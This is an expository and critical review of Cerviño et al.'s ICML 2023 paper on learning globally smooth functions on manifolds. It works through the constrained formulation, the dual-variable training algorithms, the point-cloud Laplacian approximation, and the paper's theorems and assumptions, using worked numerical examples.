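# "Learning Globally Smooth Functions on Manifolds" by Cerviño, Chamon, Haeffele, Vidal and Ribeiro (ICML 2023)

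## What problem does the paper set out to solve?

*Learning Globally Smooth Functions on Manifolds* is a machine learning paper about how to fit a model to data while keeping it as smooth as possible, so that its output changes slowly from one input to the next. Its authors are Juan Cerviño and Alejandro Ribeiro of the University of Pennsylvania, Luiz F. O. Chamon, then at the University of Stuttgart, Benjamin Haeffele of Johns Hopkins University, and René Vidal, who had posts at both Johns Hopkins and Pennsylvania. They put a first version on arXiv in October 2022, and the final text appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), held in Honolulu from 23 to 29 July 2023.

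There are two standard reasons to want a smooth model. Nearby inputs usually have similar outputs, so a model whose output jumps between them has probably fitted noise. And in a physical system, such as a robot under automatic control, a limit on how fast the output can change helps engineers guarantee stability and safety.

### Distance in a straight line and distance along the data

The usual measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of the change in a function's output to the distance between inputs. If the constant is 5, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.5. Distance here normally means straight-line distance in the ambient space, the full space of possible inputs.

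Real data seldom fill that space. A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a point in a space of 30,000 dimensions, yet photographs of one face turning from left to right trace out something close to a single curve. A manifold is a curved, lower-dimensional surface of this kind inside a larger space, and Cerviño and colleagues assume that the data lie on one. They then measure distance along it. The manifold Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest $L$ for which

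$$|f(x_1)-f(x_2)|\le L\,d_{\mathcal M}(x_1,x_2)$$

for every pair of points on the manifold $\mathcal M$, where $d_{\mathcal M}$ is the length of the shortest route that stays on the surface.

A function's Lipschitz constant depends on whether distance is measured in a straight line or along the data manifold. Suppose the data lie along a horseshoe-shaped curve whose tips are 0.2 apart in a straight line and 3 apart along the curve, and the outputs at the tips differ by 1. Any function that fits both tips has an ambient Lipschitz constant of at least 1/0.2 = 5. Measured along the curve, the constant can be as low as 1/3, which a function achieves by rising evenly from one tip to the other. The ambient constant is larger because the straight line between the tips crosses a gap that contains no data.

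If a function is differentiable, its manifold gradient at each point gives the slope in the steepest direction along the surface. The manifold Lipschitz constant is the largest of these slopes, so a condition on all pairs of points can be replaced by a condition on each point separately, which is much easier to work with.

### What was wrong with the earlier methods

Plain training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), only minimizes the average error on the training data and does not control how smooth the learned function is. One remedy is to build smoothness into the model. Spectral normalization, for instance, divides each weight matrix of a neural network by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch an input, so that no layer amplifies differences between inputs. This guarantee covers the whole ambient space, and Cerviño et al. object that the model therefore gives up flexibility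 to stay smooth on inputs that never occur.

A penalty, by contrast, encourages smoothness without enforcing it. Training minimizes the error plus a weighted measure of roughness, so the model may be smooth on average and still be steep in places within the data.

The third approach imposes a Lipschitz bound on the observed inputs as a hard constraint. Cerviño and colleagues prefer it to the others because it gives a guarantee where the data are without constraining the function elsewhere. Their objection is that it measures distance in the ambient space rather than along the manifold. The two tips of the horseshoe are 0.2 apart in ambient space, so a bound of 1 would force their outputs to be within 0.2 of each other, whatever their labels.

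Manifold regularization, which goes back to a 2005 paper by Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani, already measures smoothness along the manifold. It adds to the error a penalty on the average squared gradient there, but a function can have a low average and still be steep on a small part of the data. If the squared gradient is 0.01 on 99% of the data and 25 on the other 1%, the average is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 25, or about 0.26, while the Lipschitz constant is √25 = 5. A function with a squared gradient of 0.26 everywhere would have the same penalty but a Lipschitz constant of about 0.51.

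Manifold regularization tends to put the steep places where data are sparse. Suppose the tips of the horseshoe are labeled 0 and 1, and the middle third of the curve holds only 2% of the data, with the rest spread evenly over the outer thirds. By the calculus of variations, the function from 0 to 1 with the smallest average squared gradient has a slope inversely proportional to the density of the data. Its slope is about 0.04 on the outer thirds and 0.92 on the middle third. Its average squared gradient is 0.018, against 0.11 for the even climb, so manifold regularization gives it a lower penalty, although its steepest slope is nearly three times as large. This may even help a classifier, since a sparse stretch is a sensible place for a boundary, but it is a bad place for an abrupt change in a robot's output.

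### The problem in symbols

The paper's answer is its problem (3):

$$\min_{\theta,\;\rho\ge 0}\ \rho\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\le\epsilon,\qquad \|\nabla_{\mathcal M}f_\theta(z)\|^2\le\rho\ \text{ for almost every } z\in\mathcal M.$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. The first constraint requires the expected loss to be at most ε, a tolerance the user chooses. The second requires the squared norm of the manifold gradient to be at most ρ everywhere except on a set of probability zero. Minimizing ρ gives the function with the smallest manifold Lipschitz constant, $L=\sqrt\rho$, among those that satisfy the first constraint. Unlabeled inputs also help, because they show where the manifold lies.

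Suppose only the two tips of the horseshoe are labelled, 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared error averaged over them. With ε = 0, the function must match both labels, and the smoothest one rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the horseshoe's length of 3, so ρ = 1/9. With ε = 0.01, the function can miss each label by 0.1, so it needs to rise by only 0.8 over the same length, and ρ falls to about 0.07. With ε = 0.25, the constant function 1/2 is allowed, so ρ is zero.

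The user sets the required accuracy, and the method finds the smoothness bound ρ. The paper describes its advantage over manifold regularization as a guarantee that ρ bounds the squared gradient. That guarantee holds, but the user can't choose ρ. An engineer who needs a slope below 2 for a stability proof might solve problem (3) and get a bound of 3 on the slope. The engineer needs the reverse problem, which fixes ρ and minimizes the loss.

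In Remark 1, Cerviño et al. describe three choices in their formulation as arbitrary. They could have bounded the loss at each point instead of on average, bounded the gradient on average instead of at each point, or fixed the smoothness and minimized the loss. They picked problem (3) as the most natural meeting point of ambient Lipschitz bounds and manifold regularization, but they consider all eight possible combinations "of interest" and state that their techniques can be adapted to the other seven.

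### Penalties or constraints

Problem (3) is an instance of constrained learning, where requirements are imposed as bounds rather than added to the quantity that training minimizes. Chamon and Ribeiro argued for this approach in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020), pointing out that people tend to state requirements as constraints. A penalty replaces the stated threshold with a weight, whose right value depends on the data, the model and any other penalties. Moreover, the classical guarantees for penalized training cover the sum of error and penalty, so a model can meet them on new data and still violate the requirement. Chamon and Ribeiro also proved that, under mild assumptions, any class of models that is learnable in the ordinary sense is learnable under both average and pointwise constraints.

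In a 2023 talk, *Learning under requirements*, Chamon presented constrained learning as the missing piece in automated engineering. Slides with the same title, dated March 2024, list manifold smoothness as one application, citing the ICML paper, alongside fairness, robustness and safe reinforcement learning. In one of their examples, a model predicts whether offenders will reoffend, and a limit on how far its prediction rates may differ between races lowers accuracy from 68% to 67%. The slides first describe constrained learning as "the right way" to learn under requirements, but by the end describe it as "a good tool". In a keynote at a NeurIPS workshop in San Diego on 7 December 2025, *The 5 W's and H of constrained learning*, Chamon returned to the larger ambition of a shift to "engineered intelligence that explicitly does what we want".

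For convex problems (roughly, those whose trade-off curves have no dents), under standard conditions, there is a penalty weight for which minimizing the penalized sum recovers the constrained solution. For non-convex problems there may be no such weight. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example. The problem is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, and the solution is x = π/6. The penalized version minimizes cos x + c sin x for a fixed weight c. This sum is concave, so its minimum is always at an end of the interval, and no weight gives π/6. The minimum is at π/2 if c is below 1, which breaks the constraint, and at 0 if c is above 1, which satisfies the constraint by far more than necessary. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contains a similar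 example, with an agent that moves among three states.

The same example also causes trouble for constrained methods. Ramirez and colleagues note that the simplest algorithm that adjusts the weight during training does not converge on it, and they need a damped version to reach π/6. Their practical evidence concerns how hard the methods are to tune. In a task where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%, none of 20 penalty weights brought the average within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of 20 step sizes did for the adaptive method. The adaptive method had 84% accuracy at the target, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest to the target while meeting the requirement. They concede that a finer search might well find a weight that works. All three organized the 2025 workshop with Ribeiro, so theirs is not an outside assessment.

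Some recent work is more favorable to penalties. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) study problems with "hidden convexity", which look non-convex but become strongly convex after a one-to-one change of variables. For these problems, varying the penalty weight across its range reaches every optimal trade-off. However, evenly spaced weights give solutions that cluster on some parts of the trade-off curve and miss others, which lends some support to the complaint about tuning. *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026) offers a statistical reason why moderate penalties often work: the ideal weights on the constraints tend towards zero as the sample grows. This argument may fail in deep learning, where parameters can far outnumber observations. *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) takes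 a middle course, placing constraints on individual samples and solving a sequence of penalized problems instead of a single fixed one. Ramirez and colleagues do not object to classical penalty methods of that sort. They object to fixed weights, and only when a requirement must be met; for regularizers and soft preferences, they think a penalty may fit better.

Problem (3) is non-convex in the parameters of a neural network but convex in the function $f$ itself, because the paper assumes a convex loss, the squared gradient at a point is convex in $f$, and the maximum of convex quantities is convex. Jiang and colleagues' theorem does not carry over directly, since it needs a one-to-one change of variables and swapping two hidden neurons leaves a network's function unchanged. But the paper also assumes a network rich enough to approximate any mixture of the functions it can represent, so the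 cosine trap should mostly disappear, and a penalty on the *largest* squared gradient, with the right weight, should come close to the same optimum. The argument about averages is therefore the stronger one against manifold regularization. This reading fits the paper's abstract, which describes the problem as equivalent to manifold regularization with dynamic weights. That is still a penalty, but its weights differ from point to point and change during training.

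A bound that must hold everywhere is hard to enforce because training uses only samples. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) reports penalized networks that satisfy a requirement at every point of a fixed grid but violate it in between, and a gradient bound checked only at data points can fail in the same way. *Everywhere Learning* (2026), by Boero, Hounie and colleagues including Chamon and Ribeiro, gives a simple example. Choose θ to minimize (θ − 1)², subject to θ ≤ x for almost every x in a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The true solution is θ = 0, but with N samples the solution is the smallest sampled x. If x is uniform, the error shrinks like 1/N. If values near 0 are rare enough, it shrinks like 1/log N, so squaring the number of samples only halves the error, and other distributions make it slower still. This doesn't contradict Chamon and Ribeiro's 2020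 result, which only required the learned solution to be not much worse than the true optimum. A solution that looked better than the optimum, because the sample missed the points where the constraint is binding, also met that requirement. In problem (3), the computed ρ can therefore be too low if the function is steep in a region with almost no data.

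## How does the method find the smoothest function that fits?

Problem (3) has one bound on the loss and infinitely many on the gradient, one for each point of the manifold. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, minimizes a single quantity and can't handle bounds directly. Cerviño and colleagues therefore use the dual problem, which has a weight, or dual variable, for each bound. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the loss and the gradient terms, and the weights are updated along the way.

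### Deriving the dual problem

Let μ ≥ 0 be the weight of the loss bound and λ(z) ≥ 0 the weight of the gradient bound at the point z. Multiply the amount by which the model exceeds each bound by that bound's weight, add everything to ρ, and the result is the Lagrangian:

$$\rho+\mu\big(\mathbb E[\ell]-\epsilon\big)+\int\lambda\,\big(\|\nabla_{\mathcal M}f_\theta\|^2-\rho\big)\,p\,dV.$$

Here $\mathbb E[\ell]$ is the expected loss, $p$ is the density of the data, and $dV$ is a small piece of the manifold's volume, so the integral is an average over the data. Solving the dual problem means finding the smallest value of the Lagrangian for each choice of weights, then choosing the weights that make this value largest.

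The bound ρ appears twice. Collecting its terms gives

$$\rho\Big(1-\int\lambda\,p\,dV\Big)+\mu\big(\mathbb E[\ell]-\epsilon\big)+\int\lambda\,\|\nabla_{\mathcal M}f_\theta\|^2\,p\,dV.$$

If λ averages more than one over the data, the first bracket is negative, and a large enough ρ makes the whole expression as low as one likes. Such weights can't be the best ones. If λ averages less than one, the best ρ is zero and the first term vanishes, but scaling λ up until it averages one can only raise the last term. So nothing is lost by requiring λ to average exactly one, and ρ then drops out:

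$$\max_{\mu,\lambda\ge0}\ \min_\theta\ \ \mu\big(\mathbb E[\ell]-\epsilon\big)+\int\lambda\,\|\nabla_{\mathcal M}f_\theta\|^2\,p\,dV\quad\text{subject to}\quad\int\lambda\,p\,dV=1.$$

(In Appendix A, Cerviño et al. state that the minimum over ρ is minus infinity whenever the average differs from one. With ρ ≥ 0, as in problem (3), this is only true above one, but the conclusion is the same.)

A weighted average can enforce a bound at every point because the weights can vary. Suppose three samples have squared gradients of 1, 1 and 4. With equal weights the average is 2, and with all the weight on the third sample it is 4, the largest of the three. For a fixed function, then, the λ that maximizes the average makes it equal to the largest squared gradient. The goal in problem (3) is to find the function that makes this maximum smallest. The dual problem reverses the order, with the weights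 chosen first and the function second. For a neural network the two orders can give different values, and the paper's first two propositions deal with that difference.

### Manifold regularization with moving weights

Dividing by μ and dropping the constant leaves

$$\mathbb E[\ell]+\frac1\mu\int\lambda\,\|\nabla_{\mathcal M}f_\theta\|^2\,p\,dV.$$

With λ equal to 1 everywhere and μ fixed, this is ordinary manifold regularization with penalty weight 1/μ. The paper's central claim, that problem (3) amounts to manifold regularization with dynamic weights, refers to λ, which shifts towards the steep regions during training. (Remark 3 has the correspondence right. Appendix F has a second version, with λ = 1/N and μ itself as the penalty weight, which doesn't fit the formulas around it.)

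On the horseshoe with only 2% of its data in the middle third, the weights λ exactly cancel the uneven sampling. With weights, the best slope is inversely proportional to λp instead of to the density $p$ alone, so an even climb requires λp to be constant. This means a λ of about 0.68 on the outer thirds and 16.7 on the middle third. Averaged over the data, these weights come to one, since 0.98 × 0.68 + 0.02 × 16.7 ≈ 1.

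The other dual variable, μ, is the rate at which ρ falls as the tolerance ε increases. On the horseshoe, μ is 1.78 when ε is 0.01, so raising ε by 0.001 would lower ρ by a little less than 0.0018. The matching penalty weight is 1/1.78, or 0.56, which a user of manifold regularization would have to find by trial and error. As ε approaches zero, μ grows without limit.

The best function on the horseshoe is equally steep everywhere, so every gradient bound matters. Usually only some do. Suppose we add a third label of 1 a third of the way along the curve from the tip labelled 0. The function must now rise from 0 to 1 in the first third and can be flat after that, so λ is concentrated on the first third and is zero on the rest of the curve. In a navigation test where an agent learns to steer around obstacles, Cerviño et al. find that the learned weights are largest near the corners of the obstacles,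 where the agent has to turn sharply.

Because the weight λ is zero on the last two-thirds of that curve, the Lagrangian doesn't penalize steepness there. If the function becomes steep there, λ rises again and restores the penalty, so the weights can keep rising and falling during training.

### One round of training

Nobody knows $p$ in practice, so averages over N samples replace the integrals, and λ becomes a list of N numbers that average one. Each round consists of the paper's updates (16) to (19):

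$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\nabla_\theta L$$

$$\mu\leftarrow\Big[\mu+\eta_\mu\Big(\tfrac1N\sum_n\ell(f_\theta(x_n),y_n)-\epsilon\Big)\Big]_+$$

$$\tilde\lambda(x_n)=\lambda(x_n)+\eta_\lambda\|\nabla_{\mathcal M}f_\theta(x_n)\|^2$$

$$\lambda\leftarrow\text{the nearest non-negative weights to }\tilde\lambda\text{ that sum to }N$$

The η's are step sizes, and the subscript + means that negative results become zero. The first line is ordinary gradient descent on the weighted sum, and the algorithms allow several such steps per round. The second line raises μ when the average loss exceeds ε, so that accuracy counts for more, and lowers μ otherwise. The third adds to each sample's weight in proportion to its squared gradient, and the fourth restores the total of these weights.

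The three samples from earlier have squared gradients of 1, 1 and 4. Suppose each starts with a weight of 1 and the step is 0.1, the value in the paper's robot experiments. The third line gives weights of 1.1, 1.1 and 1.4. These sum to 3.6 instead of 3, and subtracting 0.2 from each gives the nearest weights with the right sum, which are 0.9, 0.9 and 1.2. The weighted average of the squared gradients rises from 2 to 2.2. A sample gains weight if its squared gradient is above the average of the three and loses weight if it is below, so the update doesn't need the value of ρ. If the function stayed the same, the weights would reach 0, 0 and 3 after ten rounds, and the weighted average would be 4. But the function changes too, and the extra penalty flattens it at the third sample.

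Appendix F allows the last line to rescale the weights instead of projecting them, though both of the paper's algorithms as printed use the projection. The two give different results. Rescaling 1.1, 1.1 and 1.4 gives about 0.92, 0.92 and 1.17, and if the function stays the same, the weights eventually settle at 0.5, 0.5 and 2, in proportion to the squared gradients. The weighted average then stops at 3 instead of reaching 4. Rescaling therefore produces a softened maximum, although Cerviño et al. distinguish their method from a 2020 one by Krishnan and colleagues on the grounds that the earlier method minimizes a soft substitute for the Lipschitz constant.

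Suppose μ is 5, the tolerance is 0.01, the average loss is 0.05 and the step is 0.5. Then μ rises by 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, to 5.02, and the penalty weight 1/μ falls from 0.2 to 0.1992. If the loss later drops to 0.004, μ falls by 0.5 × 0.006 = 0.003.

The loss can be far above ε but never more than ε below it, so this update raises μ quickly and lowers it slowly. In the paper's ground-robot experiment on grass, μ starts at 5, its step is 0.01 and ε is 0.005, so μ can fall by at most 0.00005 per round. Over the 10,000 epochs of training, μ stays above 4.5 even if the model meets the loss bound in every round. When that happens, the starting value of μ works much like the hand-picked penalty weight that the method was supposed to replace.

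### Slopes from neighbouring samples

The λ update needs the manifold gradient at each sample, but the manifold is unknown. Cerviño et al. estimate the gradient from nearby samples:

$$\|\nabla_{\mathcal M}f_\theta(x)\|\approx\max_{u\text{ near }x}\frac{|f_\theta(u)-f_\theta(x)|}{d(u,x)},$$

where $u$ runs over the neighbourhood of $x$, which contains either all samples within a distance δ or a fixed number of the closest ones. If a sample has an output of 0.50, and its two neighbours have outputs of 0.53 at distance 0.1 and 0.40 at distance 0.2, the ratios are 0.3 and 0.5. The estimate is 0.5, and 0.25 goes into the λ update.

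On a surface, the estimate can be too low if no neighbour lies in the steepest direction. If the function has a constant slope, the value measured towards a neighbour 60 degrees to the side is only half of it. The estimate can be too high if the neighbourhood is too wide. With straight-line distances and a δ of 0.25, the two tips of the horseshoe count as neighbours, and the method would try to flatten a slope of 5 that doesn't exist along the curve.

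The user also chooses the distance $d$. For physical systems, Cerviño et al. suggest the work needed to move between two states. For images, they suggest a measure of perceptual similarity or the distance between learned representations. Their robot experiments use straight-line distance between nearby samples. In practice, the choice of distance and neighbourhood therefore determines the "manifold".

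The gradient term doesn't require labels, so it can also use unlabelled samples. With N labelled and Ñ unlabelled samples, the loss is still an average over the N labelled ones, but the gradient term is an average over all N + Ñ. Each of these N + Ñ samples has its own weight λ, and the weights must average one. An unlabelled sample in a region where the function is steep gains weight just as a labelled one does.

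### The point-cloud Laplacian

The paper's two algorithms differ only in how they update θ. Algorithm 1 puts the neighbour estimates directly into the weighted sum and recomputes them at every gradient step. Algorithm 2 replaces the gradient term with one based on a point-cloud Laplacian, a matrix built once from the distances between samples, and uses the neighbour estimates only when it updates λ. Algorithm 2 takes less computation, but its matrix takes up memory. For the 6,000 samples in the paper's quadrotor experiment, a full matrix has 36 million entries. Cerviño et al. report that their method takes about 10% longer to train than manifold regularization and roughly twice as long as ERM.

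At a point $z$, the point-cloud Laplacian of $f_\theta$ is

$$\mathbf L f_\theta(z)=\frac1N\sum_{u}W(z,u)\,[f_\theta(z)-f_\theta(u)],$$

where $u$ runs over the N samples.

It compares the output at $z$ with the outputs at the samples, and the factor $W$ gives close samples the most weight. $W$ is proportional to $e^{-\|z-u\|^2/4t}$, divided by the square roots of the local sample densities at $z$ and at the sample $u$. The "temperature" $t$ sets what counts as close. The two tips of the horseshoe are connected if $t$ is 0.01, where the exponential is 0.37, and practically unconnected if $t$ is 0.001, where it is 0.00005.

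Proposition 3 justifies the replacement. With enough samples, and with a probability as close to one as desired,

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f_\theta(z_i)\,\mathbf L f_\theta(z_i)\,\lambda(z_i)\quad\text{is close to}\quad\int_{\mathcal M}\|\nabla_{\mathcal M}f_\theta(z)\|^2\lambda(z)\,dV(z),$$

and this holds for all permitted functions and weights at once, as it must if both change during training. The λ of this proposition is a density over the manifold, so in the dual problem the product λp takes its place.

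The proof has two steps. The first uses Green's identity, which is integration by parts on a manifold, to rewrite the integral of the squared gradient as the integral of $f_\theta$ times its weighted Laplacian, which involves second derivatives. For example, with $f(x)=\sin\pi x$ on the interval from 0 to 1 and uniform weights, the integrals of $f'^2$ and $-f f''$ both equal $\pi^2/2$.

The second step is to show that the point-cloud Laplacian converges to the weighted Laplacian. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random quantities is likely to be from its expected value, bounds the difference between a sum over samples and an integral. Cerviño et al. then expand $f_\theta$ and λ around the point $z$. Because the exponential is symmetric, the first-order changes in $f_\theta$ cancel out, leaving the weighted Laplacian plus an error of order √t. For that error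 to vanish, $t$ must shrink as the sample size $N$ grows, slightly more slowly than $N^{-1/(d+2)}$ for a manifold of dimension $d$. At about that rate, a $t$ of 0.1 corresponds to 1,000 samples on a curve and a trillion on a ten-dimensional manifold. In the experiments, Cerviño et al. set $t$ by hand to values from 0.005 to 35.

Using this result requires applying the weights twice, once in the outer average and once inside the Laplacian, because the Laplacian's definition assumes that the samples come from the weighted density, whereas real samples come from $p$. For example, two neighbouring samples might have outputs 1 and 2, weights 1.5 and 0.5, and $W=1$. With the weights only on the outside, the sum is 1.5 × 1 × (1 − 2) + 0.5 × 2 × (2 − 1) = −0.5, so the penalty is negative even though the function varies. Subtracting 1 from both outputs changes the sum to +0.5, though their difference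 is unchanged. With the weights in both places, the sum is 0.75 in both cases. In Appendix J, Cerviño et al. apply the weights only outside an ordinary Laplacian when illustrating the effect of λ on the two-moons data.

Proposition 3 also requires the functions to be zero on the boundary of the manifold, if it has one. The horseshoe's boundary is its two tips, and one tip has the label 1, so this example doesn't meet the condition. For the even climb, the second derivative is zero, so Green's identity without a boundary term would give an average squared gradient of 0 instead of 1/9. This probably limits the proof more than the computation. With the weights in both places, the sum is essentially a weighted sum of squared differences between samples, which is positive for any sloping function.

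The conditions on λ are harder to meet. It must stay above some positive constant everywhere, and its first and second derivatives must be bounded. The lower bound is needed because computing $W$ involves dividing by the square root of the local density, and the result grows without bound as that density approaches zero. But the updates push λ to zero wherever the function is less steep than at its steepest points. At the three samples, λ reaches zero in ten rounds if the function doesn't change, and on the horseshoe with a third label, the correct λ is zero on two-thirds of the curve. So the better the method identifies the steepest points, the further it moves from the conditions of Proposition 3. Cerviño and colleagues acknowledge in Appendix F that the conditions "might be difficult to secure in practice", and describe Algorithm 1 as less restrictive but requiring more computation.

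One could keep every weight at or above a small floor. With a floor of 0.1, the three samples would end up with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.8 and a weighted average of 3.8, only 5% below the true maximum. In effect, this minimizes 90% of the maximum plus 10% of the ordinary average. However, the printed algorithms only keep the weights from going negative, and a floor would not stop λ from jumping between one sample and the next. Algorithm 1 needs neither a floor nor a λ without jumps, because it never divides by λ, but Cerviño et al. built the point-cloud Laplacian for the robot experiments.

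## What do the theorems guarantee about smoothness, generalization and robustness?

Problem (3) concerns every point of the manifold and the true distribution of the data, but the algorithm works on the dual problem with only N samples. Proposition 1 compares the optimal value of problem (3), P\*, with the value of the dual problem computed from the samples, D̂\*. Proposition 2 bounds the slope and the loss of a function that solves the sample-based problem.

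### The five assumptions

Cerviño and colleagues prove both results under these assumptions:

1. The loss is convex in the prediction and lies between 0 and some maximum B. It changes by at most M times the change in the prediction.
2. The model class is rich. For any average of functions in the class, some single model in the class comes within ν of it at every point of the manifold, in both value and slope.
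3. At any point, the slopes of two models in the class differ by at most G times the difference in their outputs.
4. Sample averages are reliable. With probability 1 − δ, the average loss over N independent samples is within ζ of the expected loss for all models at once, and the average output is within ζ̂ of the expected output. Both margins shrink as N grows, typically like 1/√N.
5. Some model in the class meets the loss tolerance with room to spare: its expected loss is below ε − Mν.

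Squared error satisfies the first assumption as long as outputs and labels stay within a fixed range. The fifth assumption is included because, when the best model meets a constraint with no slack, the sample-based problem can reject that model however much data there is. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two models whose expected losses are 1/16 and 1/8. The better model meets the true constraints exactly, but random error makes it violate one of them in any finite sample, so the sample-based problem picks the worse model.

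### Why the dual problem gives nearly the right answer

Proposition 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − 5δ,

$$|P^\star-\hat D^\star|\le O(\nu)+(1+\Delta)\,\zeta(N,\delta)+O(\hat\zeta(N,\delta)),$$

where Δ is the larger of the optimal values of μ in the true and the sample-based dual problems. A richer class makes ν smaller, and more data makes ζ and ζ̂ smaller.

Because of the factor Δ, sampling error loosens the bound more when the tolerance ε is strict. On the horseshoe with ε = 0.01, μ is 1.78. If Δ is about equal to μ, a sampling error of 0.01 in the loss adds 0.028 to the bound, compared with a ρ of 0.07. With ε = 0.0001, μ is about 22, and the same sampling error adds 0.23, which is more than twice ρ.

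The ν term comes from the duality gap, the difference between the optimal values of problem (3) and its dual. The proof bounds this gap by replacing the model class with its convex hull, which contains every average of models in the class. The average of two networks is a wider network that runs both side by side and averages their outputs, so it usually lies outside the original class. The problem over the hull is convex and, given the slack from Assumption 5, has no duality gap.

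By Assumption 2, the original class contains a network within ν of the best function in the hull. Switching to that network raises the loss by at most Mν and the steepest slope by at most ν. To make room for the extra loss, the proof starts from the best function in the hull for the stricter tolerance ε − Mν. If P_ν and μ_ν are the optimal value and loss weight of that stricter problem, the steps of the proof give

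$$P^\star-\nu\big(M\mu_\nu+2\sqrt{P_\nu}+\nu\big)\le D^\star\le P^\star,$$

where D\* is the value of the dual problem with the true distribution. On the horseshoe with squared error, M is 2, and a ν of 0.001 allows a gap of at most about 0.005.

This argument follows Chamon and colleagues, who only needed a network whose values match those of the averaged function on average over the data. Cerviño and colleagues also need the slopes to match, and they need the match to hold everywhere, because their constraint applies to the slope at each point.

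### Smooth at the samples or everywhere

In the last preprint, from February 2023, Cerviño and colleagues stated Proposition 2 as a bound on the squared gradient over the whole manifold. The published version covers only the samples:

$$\max_n\|\nabla_{\mathcal M}f(x_n)\|^2\le P^\star+O(\nu)+(1+\Delta)\zeta+O(\hat\zeta)+\hat\mu^\star\Big|\tfrac1N\sum_n\ell(f(x_n),y_n)-\epsilon\Big|.$$

It also bounds the expected loss by ε + ζ.

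The change was necessary because the preprint's proof shows only that the slope at any sample is at most the largest slope on the manifold, plus a small correction. This is true of any function. Proving the theorem requires the reverse, a limit on the slope between samples given the slopes at the samples.

Corollary 1, new in the published text, uses the slopes at the samples to bound the slope everywhere on the manifold, under two more conditions. The slope must change by at most L per unit of distance along the manifold, and every point must lie within distance h of a sample. The slope anywhere is then at most the largest slope at a sample plus Lh. For example, if the largest slope at a sample is 0.27, L is 2 and h is 0.1, no slope exceeds 0.47.

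The rate at which the slope changes and h are both hard to control. The function tanh(wx) has a maximum slope of w, but its slope can change at a rate of up to 0.77w². For w = 10, that rate is 77, so h must be below 0.013 to keep the correction under 1. Halving h requires about twice as many evenly spread samples on a curve and about a thousand times as many on a ten-dimensional manifold.

Random samples can also leave a gap where the function has to rise. If the middle third of the horseshoe holds 2% of the data, 100 samples have a 13% chance of missing it entirely. When they do, a function that is flat on the outer thirds and rises only in the middle has a slope of zero at every sample. The sample-based optimum is then 0 instead of 0.07, and the function's slope in the middle third is about three times the true optimum.

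"Global" describes problem (3), whose bound covers almost every point of the manifold. For the learned function, the theory gives a bound at the samples, and elsewhere only if L and h are known.

Both propositions also guarantee only that *some* exact minimizer of the Lagrangian has the stated properties. On the horseshoe with a third label, where the correct λ is zero on two-thirds of the curve, some minimizers oscillate wildly between the last two labels. A smooth minimizer also exists, but the theorem gives no way to select it. The theorem also doesn't show that gradient descent on a neural network reaches an exact minimizer, or that the updates bring μ and λ to their optimal values.

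### Problems with the assumptions

The paper does not discuss the following problems, which come from checking its assumptions directly.

Assumption 3 does not hold for networks with smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, although Cerviño and colleagues write that it does. The functions tanh(x) and tanh(2x) are both 0 at x = 0, but their slopes there are 1 and 2. The assumption would require the difference between the slopes, which is 1, to be at most G times the difference between the values, which is 0.

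Hardly any useful class satisfies this assumption. Let h be the difference between two models. Along any curve on the manifold, the assumption gives |h′| ≤ G|h|, so if h is zero at one point, it is zero along the whole curve. Two models that agree at one point of a connected manifold therefore agree everywhere. On the horseshoe, the output at one tip would determine the output at the other, so training could not fit the two labels independently.

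The problem looks fixable. The proof uses Assumption 3 only to infer that sample averages of the models' squared slopes are reliable from the fact that averages of their outputs are. One could instead assume reliable averages of the squared slopes directly. For a smooth network with bounded parameters, this follows from standard arguments as long as the weights λ are fixed and bounded.

The upper bound on the sample-based optimum D̂\* in Proposition 1 doesn't need that. It follows from substituting the true solution of problem (3) into the sample-based Lagrangian. That solution's squared slope is at most P\* at every sample, and its average loss is at most ε + ζ, so D̂\* exceeds P\* by at most μ̂\*ζ.

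It can still be too low, and here the replacement depends on the ideal weights being bounded. These weights are large wherever the function must be steep and data are scarce. In the example from *Everywhere Learning* where the error shrinks like 1/log N, all the weight belongs on the single point x = 0, so no bounded λ exists. We therefore can't expect a rate that holds for every distribution. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) studies constrained learning in the universal learning setting, where the rate may depend on the distribution.

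Assumption 2 has a smaller flaw. As printed, it must hold for every ν > 0. For a smooth network with a closed and bounded set of parameters, the function class would then have to contain all averages of its members, which a class of fixed-width networks does not. Chamon and colleagues require the assumption for one particular ν, and Proposition 1 makes sense only if it is read that way.

Remark 2 applies the theory to interpolators, models with zero loss on the training data. Cerviño and colleagues set ε = 0 and conclude that the dependence on μ disappears. But with ε = 0, Assumption 5 requires an expected loss below −Mν, which is impossible for a nonnegative loss. The conclusion also fits the preprint's bound better than the published one. Zero training loss removes the last term of the bound, but the published version also contains (1 + Δ)ζ, where Δ includes μ. On the horseshoe, μ grows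 without limit as ε approaches zero.

Assumption 4 concerns independent samples, but the 6,000 training samples in the quadrotor experiment are successive states of one 12-second flight, so the propositions as stated don't cover them.

### Do smoother functions predict better?

Proposition 2 guarantees that the expected loss on new data is at most ε + ζ. This follows from Assumption 4, which holds for every model in the class, so a network whose output changes sharply between nearby inputs gets the same guarantee if its training loss is the same. The propositions show that the sample-based problem approximates problem (3), but they do not establish whether solving problem (3) gives good predictions.

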